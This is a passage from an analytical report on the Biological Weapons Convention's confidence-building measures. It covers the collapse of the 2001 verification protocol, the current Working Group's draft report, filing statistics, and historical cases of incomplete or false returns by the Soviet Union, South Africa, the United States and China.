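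The protocol's biodefence provisions were among the most contested. Governments disagreed about how many of a programme's facilities a state should have to list. The CBM form doesn't define a "substantial" share, which is tolerable when nobody checks the answers, but in the protocol the same wording would have determined which military laboratories had to receive visitors.

### The American objections

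The Ad Hoc Group met in July 2001 to finish the draft protocol. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. The other delegations saw little point in concluding a protocol without the country with the largest biodefence programme and biotechnology industry, and the session ended without agreement. At the Fifth Review Conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate altogether. The conference adjourned in disarray, and when it resumed a year later it agreed on a modest programme of annual meetings.

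Mahley mainly argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, much as the United States argued against routine inspections in 2024. Supporters replied that the protocol did not have to catch every cheat to be worth having. A state that wanted to hide weapons work in a large, legitimate laboratory would have had to declare the laboratory and risk a visit. If it built a secret site instead, it would have had to give up the cover of legitimate work, and the discovery of an undeclared facility would itself have been evidence against it. The possibility of an investigation would have added to the risk. This seems right, but the investigations were the weak point. Another state would first have needed enough evidence to request one, then enough votes to get it approved, and the suspect could have cleaned the laboratory in the meantime.

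The second American concern was that declarations and visits could expose weaknesses in its biodefence. Others could infer which microbes a country is not ready for from a list of those against which it is developing vaccines and detectors, and a visitor might learn where a detector fails. Supporters pointed to the draft's rules on managed access, which would have let the host cover equipment, remove papers or keep visitors out of a room. Inspectors already followed similar rules at military sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States was already describing its biodefence programme in its CBM returns, so much of the added danger would have come from the visits rather than the declarations.

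American drug and biotechnology companies had a similar fear. A production strain or a fermenter's settings can be worth a great deal, and a trained visitor might recognise both. Managed access was again meant to address this. European governments, several of which had large drug industries of their own, were willing to keep working from Tóth's text. They may have judged the commercial risk to be smaller, or put a higher value on having a protocol.

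The United States called the same visits too weak to catch a cheat and too intrusive for an honest state. Critics found this odd, but the two complaints are compatible, because a visitor to a vaccine plant might well pick up a trade secret while learning nothing about what the plant does when no visitors are there. Together, though, they make the problem hard to solve, since most changes that would have made the protocol better at catching cheats would also have exposed more of what honest laboratories wanted to protect.

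Responsibility for the collapse is still a political issue. In October 2024 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) accused the United States of blocking work on a binding protocol since 2001, and linked this to its suspicions about American military biology. The United States did end the negotiations, but they might have failed anyway. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador who now chairs the Working Group, was in Geneva for the last stages of the talks. He reminded delegates in December 2024 that states parties had still been far apart on many fundamental issues.

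The Ad Hoc Group has never been formally dissolved. When the states parties created the Working Group in 2022, they specified that the decision did not "supersede, supplant or change" the older group's mandate. A government that wants to return to the protocol can therefore still say that the mandate exists, though according to CBW Events, fewer delegations have been asking to go back to the old texts.

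### The Working Group and its text on CBMs

In December 2022, the Ninth Review Conference set up the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention to develop measures, "including possible legally-binding measures", on seven topics, among them confidence-building and verification. The group has had 15 working days a year from 2023 to 2026, and it decides by consensus. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, said that creating the group ended a 21-year deadlock because it put verification back on the agenda.

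The BWC Working Group's plans for the CBMs are much less ambitious than the protocol. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair circulated that October, would have the ISU run a training programme and a network of experts to help states fill in the forms. States that find a full return too difficult could file part of one "as an interim measure" and add to it in later years. The ISU would compile factual information about returns to help states identify trends, but only within its existing mandate, which probably would not allow it to check whether a return is true.

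The most important proposal in the draft is a review of the forms, starting at the Tenth Review Conference in 2027 and repeated once in every five-year cycle. States parties could amend the existing forms or add new ones. Britain has said it could favour expanding Form A, which includes the biodefence questions, and simplifying the cover sheet. A review could address some gaps in the biodefence form, such as the lack of a threshold for a "substantial" share of resources. But any change would need consensus, and a longer form might discourage some governments from filing at all.

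None of this would make returns compulsory, because the draft only makes recommendations, offers encouragement and gives tasks to the ISU. Formal support for partial returns might even loosen the commitment a little, because a government could file the easy forms, leave out biodefence and say it was following the agreed approach. But a state that has never filed is more likely to begin with two forms than with six. The net effect would depend on whether states move on to complete returns, and the draft sets no deadline for that.

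Delegates spent much of 2026 arguing about which past proposals the text should mention. Russia wanted it to mention earlier proposals for new forms, including its own for a form on military laboratories abroad. Other governments wanted it to mention voluntary transparency measures, such as visits and reviews by other states. Some delegations see these measures as a distraction from proper verification. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), some delegates said in February that the text should list both kinds of proposal or neither.

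Delegates reached a compromise on the last day of the August session. Peru's delegate, who had led the consultations, said the new text referred to one proposal for CBMs (presumably Russia's) and to transparency measures, according to the United Nations transcript of the morning meeting. The United States and Iran asked for more time. In the afternoon Australia did too, because its small delegation could not follow all the parallel talks and was seeing the paragraph for the first time. The United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting shows that Australia withdrew its objection before the meeting ended and the chair declared the paragraph agreed.

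In this episode, consensus meant that no state objected in the end, but a delegation of one or two people may have had only an hour to read the text. CBW Events reports that several delegations had only one person available for most of the week. A government in that position could reasonably feel less committed than one that helped to write the paragraph. Treaties avoid this problem because each state has time to study the final text at home before deciding whether to join.

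### Must verification be legally binding?

The Working Group does not expect to design a verification system itself. Delegates broadly agree that the Tenth Review Conference should set up a separate open-ended working group on compliance and verification to do that, but they disagree about what the new group would be allowed to consider.

The draft uses the 2022 phrase "possible legally-binding measures". In February 2026 some delegations objected to the word "possible", arguing that every effective verification system so far had been legally binding. Others accepted that a system needs a binding core but thought that non-binding measures could reinforce it. The first group has a point about inspections, since a state is unlikely to open a military laboratory to inspectors under a political commitment that its rivals can drop at any time. But if every measure had to be binding, states could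 do nothing new until they had negotiated and ratified a treaty, and the last attempt failed after more than six years.

The United States has had doubts from the opposite direction. In February it proposed that talks on verification cover only Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many delegations resisted. Some pointed to the treaty's other prohibitions, such as the ban on helping anyone else acquire the weapons, and others wanted verification to also cover the promise of peaceful cooperation. In August the United States also raised questions about the words "legally-binding".

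At the August session, delegates agreed to wording, drafted under Dutch leadership, that follows the structure of Article I. It would have the new body discuss banned activities, microbes and toxins "including quantities", and equipment and means of delivery. The CBM biodefence form does not cover quantities. Delegates left the legal status of any future measures open.

Iran and Russia both call for legally binding verification, and CBW Events identifies them as the two delegations that raised objections in recent sessions. They may be holding out for a stronger result than the others will accept. Or they may see that they lose little by making a demand the United States is likely to refuse, and can then blame Washington for the deadlock. Their public statements are consistent with both explanations.

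By the end of August, delegates had provisionally agreed more than 93% of the report, counting text settled only in informal talks. The unsettled text included some of the oldest disputes, such as the one over economic sanctions and export controls. The report had still not been adopted when the final session, which was due to end on 11 December, opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video message at the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to strengthen the treaty, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

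If delegates adopt the report, the 2027 review conference will decide what to do with it. Talks on verification would start only after that, so a legal duty to declare biodefence programmes is years away at best. If delegates do not adopt the report, Bencini has warned, the whole process could collapse and leave states parties where they were in 2021. The CBMs would continue even then, because they rest on the decisions of 1986 and 1991, and the next returns would still be due on 15 April 2027.

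## Late, partial and missing returns

In 2025 only about a third of states parties filed by the 15 April deadline. Others filed months late, left out some of the forms or sent nothing. Most of the governments that filed also closed their returns to the public, which the rules allow but which keeps out the researchers most likely to study them. The system is usually judged by the number of returns filed each year, which doesn't show whether they were late, incomplete or closed to the public.

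### The record since 1987

*Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes 2023) charts the totals for every year from 1987 to 2023. The table's figures up to 2016 come from that chart. The 2021 figure comes from the BWC Implementation Support Unit, which gave it in January 2022, and the later figures come from CBW Events.

| Year | Returns | Share of states parties |
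|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 | 16% |
| 1991 | 43 | 36% |
| 1996 | 52 | 38% |
| 2003 | 35 | 23% |
| 2011 | 69 | 42% |
| 2016 | 83 | 48% |
| 2021 | 92 | 50% |
| 2023 | 106 | 57% |
| 2024 | 113 | 60% |
| 2025 (to 9 December) | 117 | 62% |

Participation fell by a third between 1996 and 2003, although the convention was gaining members. Governments were negotiating the protocol for much of that time, and some may have expected its compulsory declarations to replace the forms. But participation was lowest two years after the talks collapsed, so that expectation can explain only part of the decline.

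The recovery began in 2004, before the ISU existed. The ISU's reminders may still have helped, because the number of returns rose from 58 to 66 in 2007, the first year in which it ran the exchange. The number reached 83 in 2016, fell, and returned to 83 in 2019. It then grew faster, reaching 117 by 2025, with a new record every year from 2020. The first year in which half of the states parties filed was 2021.

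Sources give slightly different totals for the same year. For 2023, the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP 2023) reported 100 returns at the end of November, Shearer and colleagues counted 104, and CBW Events later gave 106. The main reason is probably that the ISU accepts returns after the year has ended. Its total for 2021 rose from 92 to 94 over the following two years. An early count can therefore make growth look slower than it was. The increase from 2022 to 2023 is only one return if the 2023 total is taken as 100, but seven if it is taken as 106.

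Duplicate versions also cause differences between counts of returns. The count of 104 leaves out four extra documents. Belgium and the United States each filed a public and a restricted version, Canada filed in English and French, and Tajikistan filed in English and Russian. In the BWC Implementation Support Unit's paper, the table for 2017 to 2021 adds up to 417 returns, but the chart of languages used covers 437 reports. The other 20 are probably second versions.

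### Late returns

The ISU had received 67 returns by the deadline in 2025, compared with 39 in 2020, according to the United Nations transcript of Feakes's briefing to delegates. Another 35 arrived by mid-August. CBW Events reported a total of 117 by 9 December, so at least 50 governments had filed late. More governments now file on time, but anyone comparing neighbouring countries on the platform in May 2025 would have found returns from only about one state party in three.

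Lateness matters more for some forms than for others. A return covers the previous calendar year, so one that arrives in December 2025 may describe events from January 2024. A laboratory's floor area will rarely have changed since then, but other governments may have spent nearly two years wondering about a new line of military research.

Filing late also lets a state read its rivals' returns before deciding how much to put in its own, though this is probably not a common motive because few officials read other countries' returns. Some contact points have told the ISU that the deadline leaves them too little time, which is plausible because they must collect a full year's data from several ministries in three and a half months.

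### Returns with forms missing

A return can be anything from a complete set of forms to a brief letter. Feakes told delegates in December 2023 that some states sent a general statement with no forms, not even the cover sheet. Others sent only the forms on which they had something new to report. A few still used old versions of the forms or had designed their own. The participation totals count each of these as one return, so they don't show how many returns are complete.

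For military transparency, it is important to know what a missing Form A, Part 2 means. The tick boxes on the cover sheet are supposed to make this clear, but Feakes found that states sometimes filled them in incompletely or unclearly, or in ways that did not match the attached forms.

This also makes it hard to establish how many states declare a biodefence programme. A count based on the cover sheets would include the errors in them. A count based on the forms would be better, but someone would have to read more than a hundred returns, most of them password-protected, in six languages. The participation totals don't show how many states declare a programme, because they count each state that submits a return, whether it declares five military laboratories or none.

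### Who is missing

Of the 183 states parties at the time, 101 filed at least once between 2017 and 2021, including 65 that filed every year, and 82 sent nothing. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's paper lists them all by name. The table below shows some of the states that matter most for military transparency, along with two large countries that rarely or never file.

| State | Returns 2017–21 (5 years) | Returns 1987–2021 (35 years) |
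|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 35 |
| Russia | 5 | 35 |
| China | 5 | 33 |
| India | 5 | 15 |
| Pakistan | 3 | 4 |
| Iran | 1 | 11 |
| North Korea | 0 | 1 |
| Indonesia | 0 | 4 |
| Viet Nam | 0 | 0 |

Nine states filed every year from 1987 to 2023: the United States, Russia, Britain, Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. China has filed every year since 1989. India had filed only twice before 2009 but then did so every year, which shows that a large country can start filing regularly without a change in its duty to file.

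North Korea's only return dates from 1990, a year before states parties added the biodefence form, so by 2021 it had never described any military research under the system. Iran filed every year from 2006 to 2011, then only in 2016 and 2021.

Most of the absent states are much less worrying. Those that had never filed by 2021 included Andorra, Nauru, Palau and Samoa, none of which has an army. A complete return from any of them would probably be mostly ticks in the "nothing to declare" column. But the list also included larger countries, such as Sudan, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and a reader can't assume that they all have nothing to declare.

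The overall filing rate is therefore a poor measure of military transparency. A return from Nauru would raise it by half a percentage point, the same as one from North Korea. The rate probably understates how much of the world's declared or suspected military biology the system covers, because nearly all of the largest military powers file. It also overstates recent progress. According to the United Nations transcript, the number of states that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025, but probably few of the states that filed for the first time had a military laboratory to declare.

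The rate also covers only member states. Eight states, including Israel, were still outside the convention in August 2025, and nobody expects returns from them. The share of the world's military biological programmes that appear in a return would be a more useful figure, but calculating it would require knowing about undeclared programmes. Even a state that files every year may file false information.

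### Who can read the returns

The public could read 31 of the 104 returns that Shearer and colleagues counted for 2023, or 30%. The share had been between 35% and 40% from 2017 to 2021, and was back at 35% in August 2025. Since 102 states had filed by then, about 36 returns were public, fewer than one for every five states parties. The number must have been about 30 in 2017, so the growth in filing has given outsiders little more to read.

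A restricted return still fulfils a state's political commitment to inform other governments. The restriction provides little secrecy from rivals, because any that belong to the convention can read the return. It mainly keeps out journalists, academics and campaigners. A government might have a respectable reason for restricting access, such as not wanting to publish the address of a laboratory that holds dangerous microbes. But these outsiders have the time and motive to compare a return with scientific papers or company records, and Shearer and colleagues point out that restrictions limit how far such outside work can make up for the lack of official analysis.

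Filing a public version and a restricted one, as Belgium and the United States did, is a reasonable compromise, because the public learns something and the government can share sensitive details only with other states parties.

Some governments also cannot yet read the restricted returns, because none of their officials have registered on the platform. By August 2025 it had about 440 registered users from 126 states parties, according to the United Nations transcript, which left 63 states parties with none.

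Language is another obstacle, because states may file in any of the UN's six official languages and the BWC Implementation Support Unit has no budget for translation. Of the reports filed from 2017 to 2021, 67% were in English, 11% in Spanish, 10% in French, 8% in Russian, 3% in Arabic and 1% in Chinese. The Chinese share is about what China's own five returns would amount to. An official who reads only English would have had to find a translator for the returns of China and Russia, two of the world's largest military powers. The new platform has offered machine translation since 2024, which should be good enough to show what a laboratory works on. It may be less reliable where the meaning depends on a word such as "defensive" or "substantial".

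### Why states do not file

The ISU has repeatedly reported receiving little information from governments about why they don't submit returns, so most of the evidence comes from people who deal with the forms. The largest study is by Shearer and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, who held 37 interviews with 53 experts from 24 countries between May 2023 and January 2024. The team agreed not to attribute remarks to the interviewees, which probably made them franker. The researchers then sorted the remarks under 73 themes and concentrated on those that came up in at least ten interviews.

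The sample leans heavily towards states that file. Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with regular filers, three with states that had recently begun and only two with states that had filed little or nothing. The team had invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries, and 11 states parties declined. The study's evidence on non-filers is therefore mostly the opinion of delegates from states that do file, though many of them have helped other countries with the forms and may know their problems well. The researchers say they recorded views without judging whether they were right.

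Interviewees gave four main explanations, one of which was the workload. An official has to work out which laboratories and programmes count, find somebody in each who can supply the data, and learn what the forms mean. The same few people often prepare reports for other bodies too, such as the World Health Organization and the UN committee that monitors efforts to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Many interviewees said the first return took far more work than later ones, for which they could update the previous year's answers.

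The ISU's 2024 poll of contact points supports this. A third of those who answered spent more than two weeks on their country's return, and another fifth spent about two weeks. Nearly half said they needed guidance or substantial help. Two weeks a year is little work for a large foreign ministry but a lot for an official who handles every disarmament treaty alone. The poll may understate the difficulty, since it reached only people whose governments had sent them to a workshop on the subject.

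The second explanation was that some governments do not think they are obliged to file. This can't be the main reason for the pattern, because the commitment is the same for the states that file and those that don't. It may still have a small effect, since an overworked official with several reports to write will presumably begin with the ones that are legally required.

Some interviewees also thought that governments saw little value in the returns. They described a vicious circle in which poor participation makes the exchange less useful, which gives states less reason to take part. This is probably partly true, but a strong effect of this kind would be hard to reconcile with six consecutive years of record participation. Many delegations also said that compiling a return was useful at home, because it showed them which agencies did what and where their laws had gaps. A government can get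 this benefit even if no other country reads its return. Officials from poorer countries valued the chance to find partners for scientific cooperation.

The last explanation, closely related to the third, was that nobody seems to analyse the returns. Contact points would apparently like this to change. In the poll, 77% saw value in discussing returns collectively, although most seldom or never looked at other countries' returns. Such discussions might encourage more careful answers, but they could also deter a government from submitting a return if it is nervous about being questioned on it in a meeting.

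Practical help and filing have both grown a great deal since 2020, while the forms have not changed, the commitment is still only politically binding, and the ISU still has no mandate to analyse what it receives. This is rough evidence that workload and inexperience, rather than the other factors, were holding back many of the states that have recently begun to file. Greater interest in biological threats, for example because of the COVID-19 pandemic, may also explain the increase.

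Bhutan's claim that small states lack technical capacity rather than political will fits this evidence. Bhutan, which has fewer than a million people, filed only occasionally until 2014 and then every year from 2015 to 2021. This record makes its claim credible and shows that a small state can overcome the problem.

The claim is much less convincing for Iran and North Korea. Iran had already filed six years in a row, so it knew how to complete the forms. North Korea has built nuclear weapons, so it could presumably assign an official to the forms for two weeks. In both cases a political decision seems more likely than a shortage of staff, and more training would probably make no difference.

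### Help for new filers

The ISU and its donors have concentrated on helping states file their first return. From 2022 to August 2025 the ISU ran 55 training activities for 1,888 participants from 145 states parties, according to the United Nations transcript. It offers a guide in six languages, an online course and comments on drafts. Officials from 22 states have explained to others how they prepare their own returns, and Britain, Cuba and the United States have formally offered assistance. Feakes attributed much of the rise in filing to this outreach. The ISU has an interest in that conclusion, but the timing supports it. Nine states filed for the first time in the first eight months of 2025, compared with one in the whole of 2020.

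Letting a state file in stages also makes the first return easier. States parties discussed this "step-by-step" approach in 2012 and 2013, on the understanding that a state would face no negative consequences for sending a "less than perfect" return and completing it later. Japan has promoted the idea since. BWPP gives the example of a country that files only Form E, the summary of its legislation, in the first year and adds other forms in the second and third.

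Having new filers start with their laws is a sensible way to build a routine, but this is the information other governments need least. Laws are usually public already, and a list of them reveals nothing about military laboratories. It might be better to start with the yes-or-no question on biodefence programmes. A state without a programme could answer in a minute and tell its neighbours something useful, while a state with one would at least have to decide whether to admit it.

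The case for this help depends on states continuing to file once they have started. There is good evidence that regular filers continue, since 63 states filed every year from 2020 to 2025. The record of newcomers is more mixed. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's paper names eight states that first filed between 2017 and 2021. Three started only in 2021, too late to show whether they would continue. Of the other five, El Salvador and the Maldives filed every year after their first return, and Suriname missed one year. The Dominican Republic stopped after two returns and Honduras after one.

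By 2021, 20 states had filed only once. Cameroon, Gabon and Malawi all sent their only return in 2016, when, as CBW Events notes, a review conference had drawn attention to the subject. They seem to have been responding to a passing campaign. The officials who completed those forms may since have changed jobs, and a successor with a single old return to consult has little more to work from than a beginner. Repeated training may therefore matter more than the first workshop. It is too early to know how many of the states that began filing after 2021 will continue.

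Funding for this work is also uncertain. Most of it comes from voluntary contributions, and Feakes warned in August 2025 that recent progress could be reversed if these contributions stopped. Feakes suggested that states parties might pay for some of the support through their regular dues. Iran preferred voluntary funds and online courses, and Meyer, the Working Group's chair, also thought online or regional training would be much cheaper than bringing officials to Geneva. When delegates went through the draft report that December, CBW Events recorded a complaint that the draft gave the ISU more tasks without more funds.

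## False and incomplete returns

A state can send its return to Geneva on time, with every form attached, and still mislead the governments that read it. The Soviet Union filed each year from 1987 while running the largest known biological weapons programme. The United States left secret biodefence projects out of its returns around 2000. These cases are not equally serious, so it helps to have separate terms for them.

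- A lie is a statement that a government knows to be untrue, such as ticking "nothing to declare" on Form F when it once had a weapons programme.
- A deliberate omission leaves out something that the form asks for and the government knows about, although everything it does write is true.
- In a disputed reading, the government thinks that the form does not ask for an item, and other governments think that it does.
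- An honest mistake is an error that the people who prepared and approved the return did not know about. Britain's incomplete account of its wartime experiments, which it corrected after 20 years, is the clearest example.

To classify a real case, a reader has to know what the form asked, what the state was doing and what its officials knew. What the officials knew is usually the hardest to establish, partly because governments can be divided. A foreign ministry official may in good faith pass on a false answer from the army. For other countries, that answer is still a lie, because someone who controlled the information meant to deceive them.

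### The Soviet returns

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972. The next year its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, secretly ordered an expansion of its biological weapons programme, according to *Russia Biological Overview*, a country profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an agency that passed for a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise. Biopreparat also did real pharmaceutical research, which helped to hide its weapons work. At its height the programme employed about 65,000 people, including 30,000 to 40,000 at Biopreparat and about 15,000 in the defence ministry's microbiological institutes.

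The early CBMs made it easy for the Soviet Union to leave out its weapons programme. Until the 1991 revision, the forms had no question about whether a state had an offensive or defensive programme. A Soviet official could correctly give a laboratory's address and containment level and describe its work as microbiology. The returns from those years are therefore better described as deliberately incomplete than as lies, although omitting a high-containment weapons laboratory would have broken the rules even then. The Soviet Union did lie outside the forms, when it claimed to be complying with the treaty.

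The diplomats who sent the returns may not have known any of this. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains that the programme was classified more highly than even the nuclear one, because the treaty was about to make it illegal. Very few civilian officials had the special clearance it required. According to NTI, the secrecy kept even senior members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling body, from knowing the programme's full extent.

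The returns played no visible part in exposing the programme. In January 1984, more than three years before the first return, the American government publicly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025). One reason for suspicion was a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk that killed at least 66 people. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western analysts suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but they could not settle the matter until 1992, when Russia let a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson visit the city and interview survivors. The team concluded that the spores had come from the laboratory.

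Much better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist at a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, fled to Britain and described a programme far larger than Western intelligence had supposed. The American president and the British prime minister pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to deal with it, and the two sides began visiting each other's suspect sites. The Soviet hosts denied doing any offensive work. After touring American laboratories, Soviet officials accused the United States of continuing its own.

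### Russia's Form F

In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the Soviet programme and banned offensive work by decree. Russia then declared a past offensive programme on Form F, which was new in that year's exchange. NTI lists three large gaps in the declaration: Biopreparat, the Sverdlovsk accident and the genetic engineering of microbes for weapons. Biopreparat had employed roughly half of the people in the programme.

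The Russian declaration admitted part of the programme and deliberately omitted the rest. An honest mistake is hardly possible, since anyone who knew enough to describe the programme would have known about the missing half. But Yeltsin may not have decided what to omit. NTI reports that generals who wanted the programme to continue were said to have undermined the declaration. Western governments could notice the gaps at once, because Pasechnik had worked for Biopreparat, the organisation missing from the declaration. Later in 1992 Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, defected to the United States and supplied much more detail.

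In September 1992 Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its biological facilities. The three countries exchanged some visits to non-military sites but never agreed on visits to military ones, and the process ended in 1996. Russia later withdrew its confession. According to Zilinskas, it has officially maintained since Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999 that the Soviet Union did only defensive research, which the treaty allows. That contradicts Russia's 1992 return, and the evidence from Sverdlovsk and the defectors strongly favours the 1992 account.

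### Other past programmes

South Africa's white-minority government set up a secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, in 1981. Its scientists made assassination weapons from poisons and microbes, including cigarettes contaminated with anthrax. South Africa did not acknowledge an offensive programme in its 1993 return. Britain and the United States, which had learned of the project through intelligence, complained privately to the government in April 1994 that the declaration was incomplete. Most of the details became public in 1998, when scientists testified to the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission. Wouter Basson, the military doctor who had run the project, maintained that its purpose was defensive. The cigarettes make it hard to treat this as a dispute over interpretation, and the people who supplied the information for the return appear to have lied. The diplomats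 who filed it may again have known very little.

Iraq also concealed a past programme, in its case from UN inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. It admitted making biological agents for weapons only in July 1995, after the inspectors had found that it had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could use. It admitted filling bombs and missile warheads the following month, after a senior official, Hussein Kamel, defected. The CBM forms played no part in exposing the programme. The inspectors could demand import records and visit factories, powers that a government reading another's Form F does not have.

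A return can also omit a past programme because the form does not cover it. Japan's Unit 731, probably the deadliest biological weapons programme ever, carried out experiments on prisoners and biological attacks in China that, according to NTI, caused as many as several hundred thousand casualties. Form F covers only the period since 1 January 1946, so Japan can correctly leave out the unit, which ceased to exist in 1945.

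### The American projects reported in 2001

On 4 September 2001 The New York Times described three secret American projects. In one, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had built and tested a model of a small Soviet germ bomb, to learn how well it would spread microbes. Officials said it lacked a fuse and other parts of a working weapon. In another, a Pentagon agency had bought commercial equipment and assembled a small germ factory in Nevada, to find out whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. The factory made only harmless bacteria. The third was a plan to reproduce a genetically altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had created, and to test the American vaccine against it.

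The United States had filed a return every year and described a large biodefence programme, but had mentioned none of this work. Officials replied that all three projects were defensive and consistent with the treaty. They also told the newspaper that the need to keep such work secret was one reason the Bush administration had rejected the draft protocol six weeks earlier.

The omission was more serious for some projects than for others. The Nevada factory is the clearest case. It existed only for biodefence research, so it easily met the form's threshold of a "substantial proportion" of a facility's resources. The government could perhaps have argued that the "facility" was the whole Nevada test site, which spent almost nothing on biodefence. That would be a poor reading of the form, though the wording does not rule it out.

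The CIA hired a private laboratory that did plenty of other work, so perhaps the return only had to include the contract's cost and subject. The anthrax strain had been planned but not yet made when the newspaper reported it. States do not have to declare plans, so leaving it out broke no rule.

These omissions were deliberate, though one reading of the form offers a partial defence. It was also unclear whether the treaty allowed the model bomb. Article I allows microbes for protective purposes, but its ban on means of delivery has no matching exception and covers equipment "designed" for hostile use. American officials thought a copy made for defensive tests was not designed for hostile use, but some outside lawyers disagreed. A government that expects such an argument has an extra reason to keep a project off the form, even if it believes it would win.

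Nothing in the reporting suggests that the United States was preparing to use biological weapons, a large difference from the Soviet case. But a foreign government that discovered the model bomb and the factory without hearing the American explanation could reasonably have suspected that it was. American officials would probably not have accepted the same explanation from Moscow.

That December, after letters containing anthrax had killed five people in the United States, The Baltimore Sun reported that the Army had been making anthrax powder at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The Army confirmed that it had made small amounts to test defences. A complete return might not have revealed this either, because the form covers the types of microbes at a site but not their quantity or whether they are wet or dry.

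### China's past programme and toxin research

The United States makes two complaints about China's returns, one about the past and one about the present. The State Department assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. It cites "historical information" that China produced biological weapons at two facilities, in Beijing and in the central Chinese city of Lingbao. It says China reportedly made weapons from the microbes that cause anthrax, plague, cholera and tularemia, and from the toxins ricin and botulinum. China has never identified the two facilities in its returns or disclosed that it ever had such a programme.

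These are apparently the two laboratories in the 2025 press reports. As former weapons plants, they would belong under Form F, so the threshold for declaring a current biodefence laboratory does not apply to them. Form F does not oblige a state to name every site, but if the programme existed after 1945, China had to declare it in some way.

The dates also affect whether China breached the convention. The State Department places the production before 1972, when it says China signed, but China did not sign then and joined only in November 1984. Production that stopped before 1972 would have been legal at the time, but a programme that lasted until the late 1980s would have overlapped with China's membership by several years. The department says it lacks the information to determine whether China destroyed what it had, and does not accuse it of having kept an arsenal.

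*The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not directly address these findings. It states that China has always met all its obligations, and lists the main subjects of China's yearly returns, including outbreaks, laboratories, legislation, biodefence research and vaccine plants. Past programmes are not on the list, but little can be inferred from this, because there may be nothing to report and the list ends in "etc."

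If the American assessment is right, China at least deliberately omitted information from its returns, and it lied if it ticked "nothing to declare" on Form F. Otherwise, the returns are accurate on this point. The published report cites no documents, witnesses or images that would let an outsider judge whether the assessment is right. The United States has reported questions about Chinese compliance since 1993, so the concern predates the present rivalry, but the repeated reports don't show that it is correct.

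The current complaint is that China's returns contain nothing on research into marine toxins, the poisons that some algae, shellfish and fish carry. According to the State Department, Chinese research organisations have been conducting and directing military research on them. This looks more like a dispute over what the form requires. The form lists toxin work as a biodefence activity, so a military project to detect or treat such poisons should be declared. But the same toxins cause food poisoning, and a civilian institute that characterises them for a health ministry has no reason to be included. The department mentions both "military research" and work at "Chinese institutions", but it doesn't name the institutions or say who funds them, and those facts would decide the matter under the form's rules.

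### The American findings on four states

American law requires the State Department to write this report every year, and the April 2025 edition covers 2024. The department writes it with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence and after consulting the Pentagon, and puts some findings in secret annexes. The report is one government's judgement of its rivals, and it also finds that all American activities in 2024 were consistent with the BWC.

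| State | What the State Department says about its returns | Finding on the treaty | The state's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Files yearly, but reports "nothing new to declare" on biodefence and has never revealed its military sites | Has an offensive programme, in violation | Denies it and describes the work as defence |
| North Korea | One return, in 1990, with nothing to report | Has an offensive programme, in violation | Says that it opposes biological weapons and does not have them |
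| China | Files yearly, but has disclosed no past offensive programme and no marine toxin research | Concerns, but no finding of a violation | Says that it meets all its obligations |
| Iran | Only two returns since 2011, both incomplete | Concerns, but no finding of a violation | Denies seeking biological weapons and has declared that it has no biodefence programme |

The department uses missing or thin returns as supporting evidence in arguments about Articles I and II, and none of the findings in the table is about the returns themselves. It uses the word "compliance" only for legal duties, and "adherence" for commitments that are only political. It makes adherence findings about the Vienna Document, a politically binding exchange of information about armed forces in Europe, and concludes, for example, that Armenia did not adhere to it in 2024. It could have made the same finding about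 North Korea and the CBMs. It may not have done so because the forms leave so much to each state's judgement, or because about 70 other states also filed nothing for 2024.

North Korea's 1990 return, which declared nothing, may not have been false. The United States believes that North Korea has had some biological weapons capability since at least the 1960s, but the 1990 forms did not yet cover biodefence or past programmes. A state with a weapons programme could truthfully have filed a blank return if it had no high-containment laboratory and no unusual outbreak. North Korea's failure to file anything since then is easier to criticise, because on the later forms it would have had to either admit to a weapons programme or lie.

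Iran declared in earlier returns that it had no biodefence programme, but added that it had carried out "some defensive studies" on identification, decontamination, protection and treatment. Those subjects closely match the form's list of biodefence research. Iran may hold that a few scattered studies do not amount to a national programme, and the form leaves room for that view because it never defines "programme". But UNODA's guidance on Form F counts all defensive work that a state finances. Iran's reading is therefore disputed, though Iran was fairly open about it, since a government intent on hiding the studies would not have mentioned them.

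The department says it finds it hard to tell some of Iran's permitted research from work the convention would ban, and that complete and consistent returns from Iran might help. It reports no compliance discussions with Iran or Russia in 2024. It raised its concerns about toxins with China at a meeting on chemical weapons. Article V of the convention provides for consultations about such problems, but nothing in the report suggests that an incomplete return led to any that year.

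American judgements of Russia have hardened. NTI quotes the 2010 report, which found no indications that Russia's dual-use research served a banned purpose. By 2013 the State Department thought the purpose unclear, and it now says flatly that Russia has an offensive programme. By its own account, Russia has reported nothing new about biodefence throughout this period, so something other than the returns presumably changed the department's mind.

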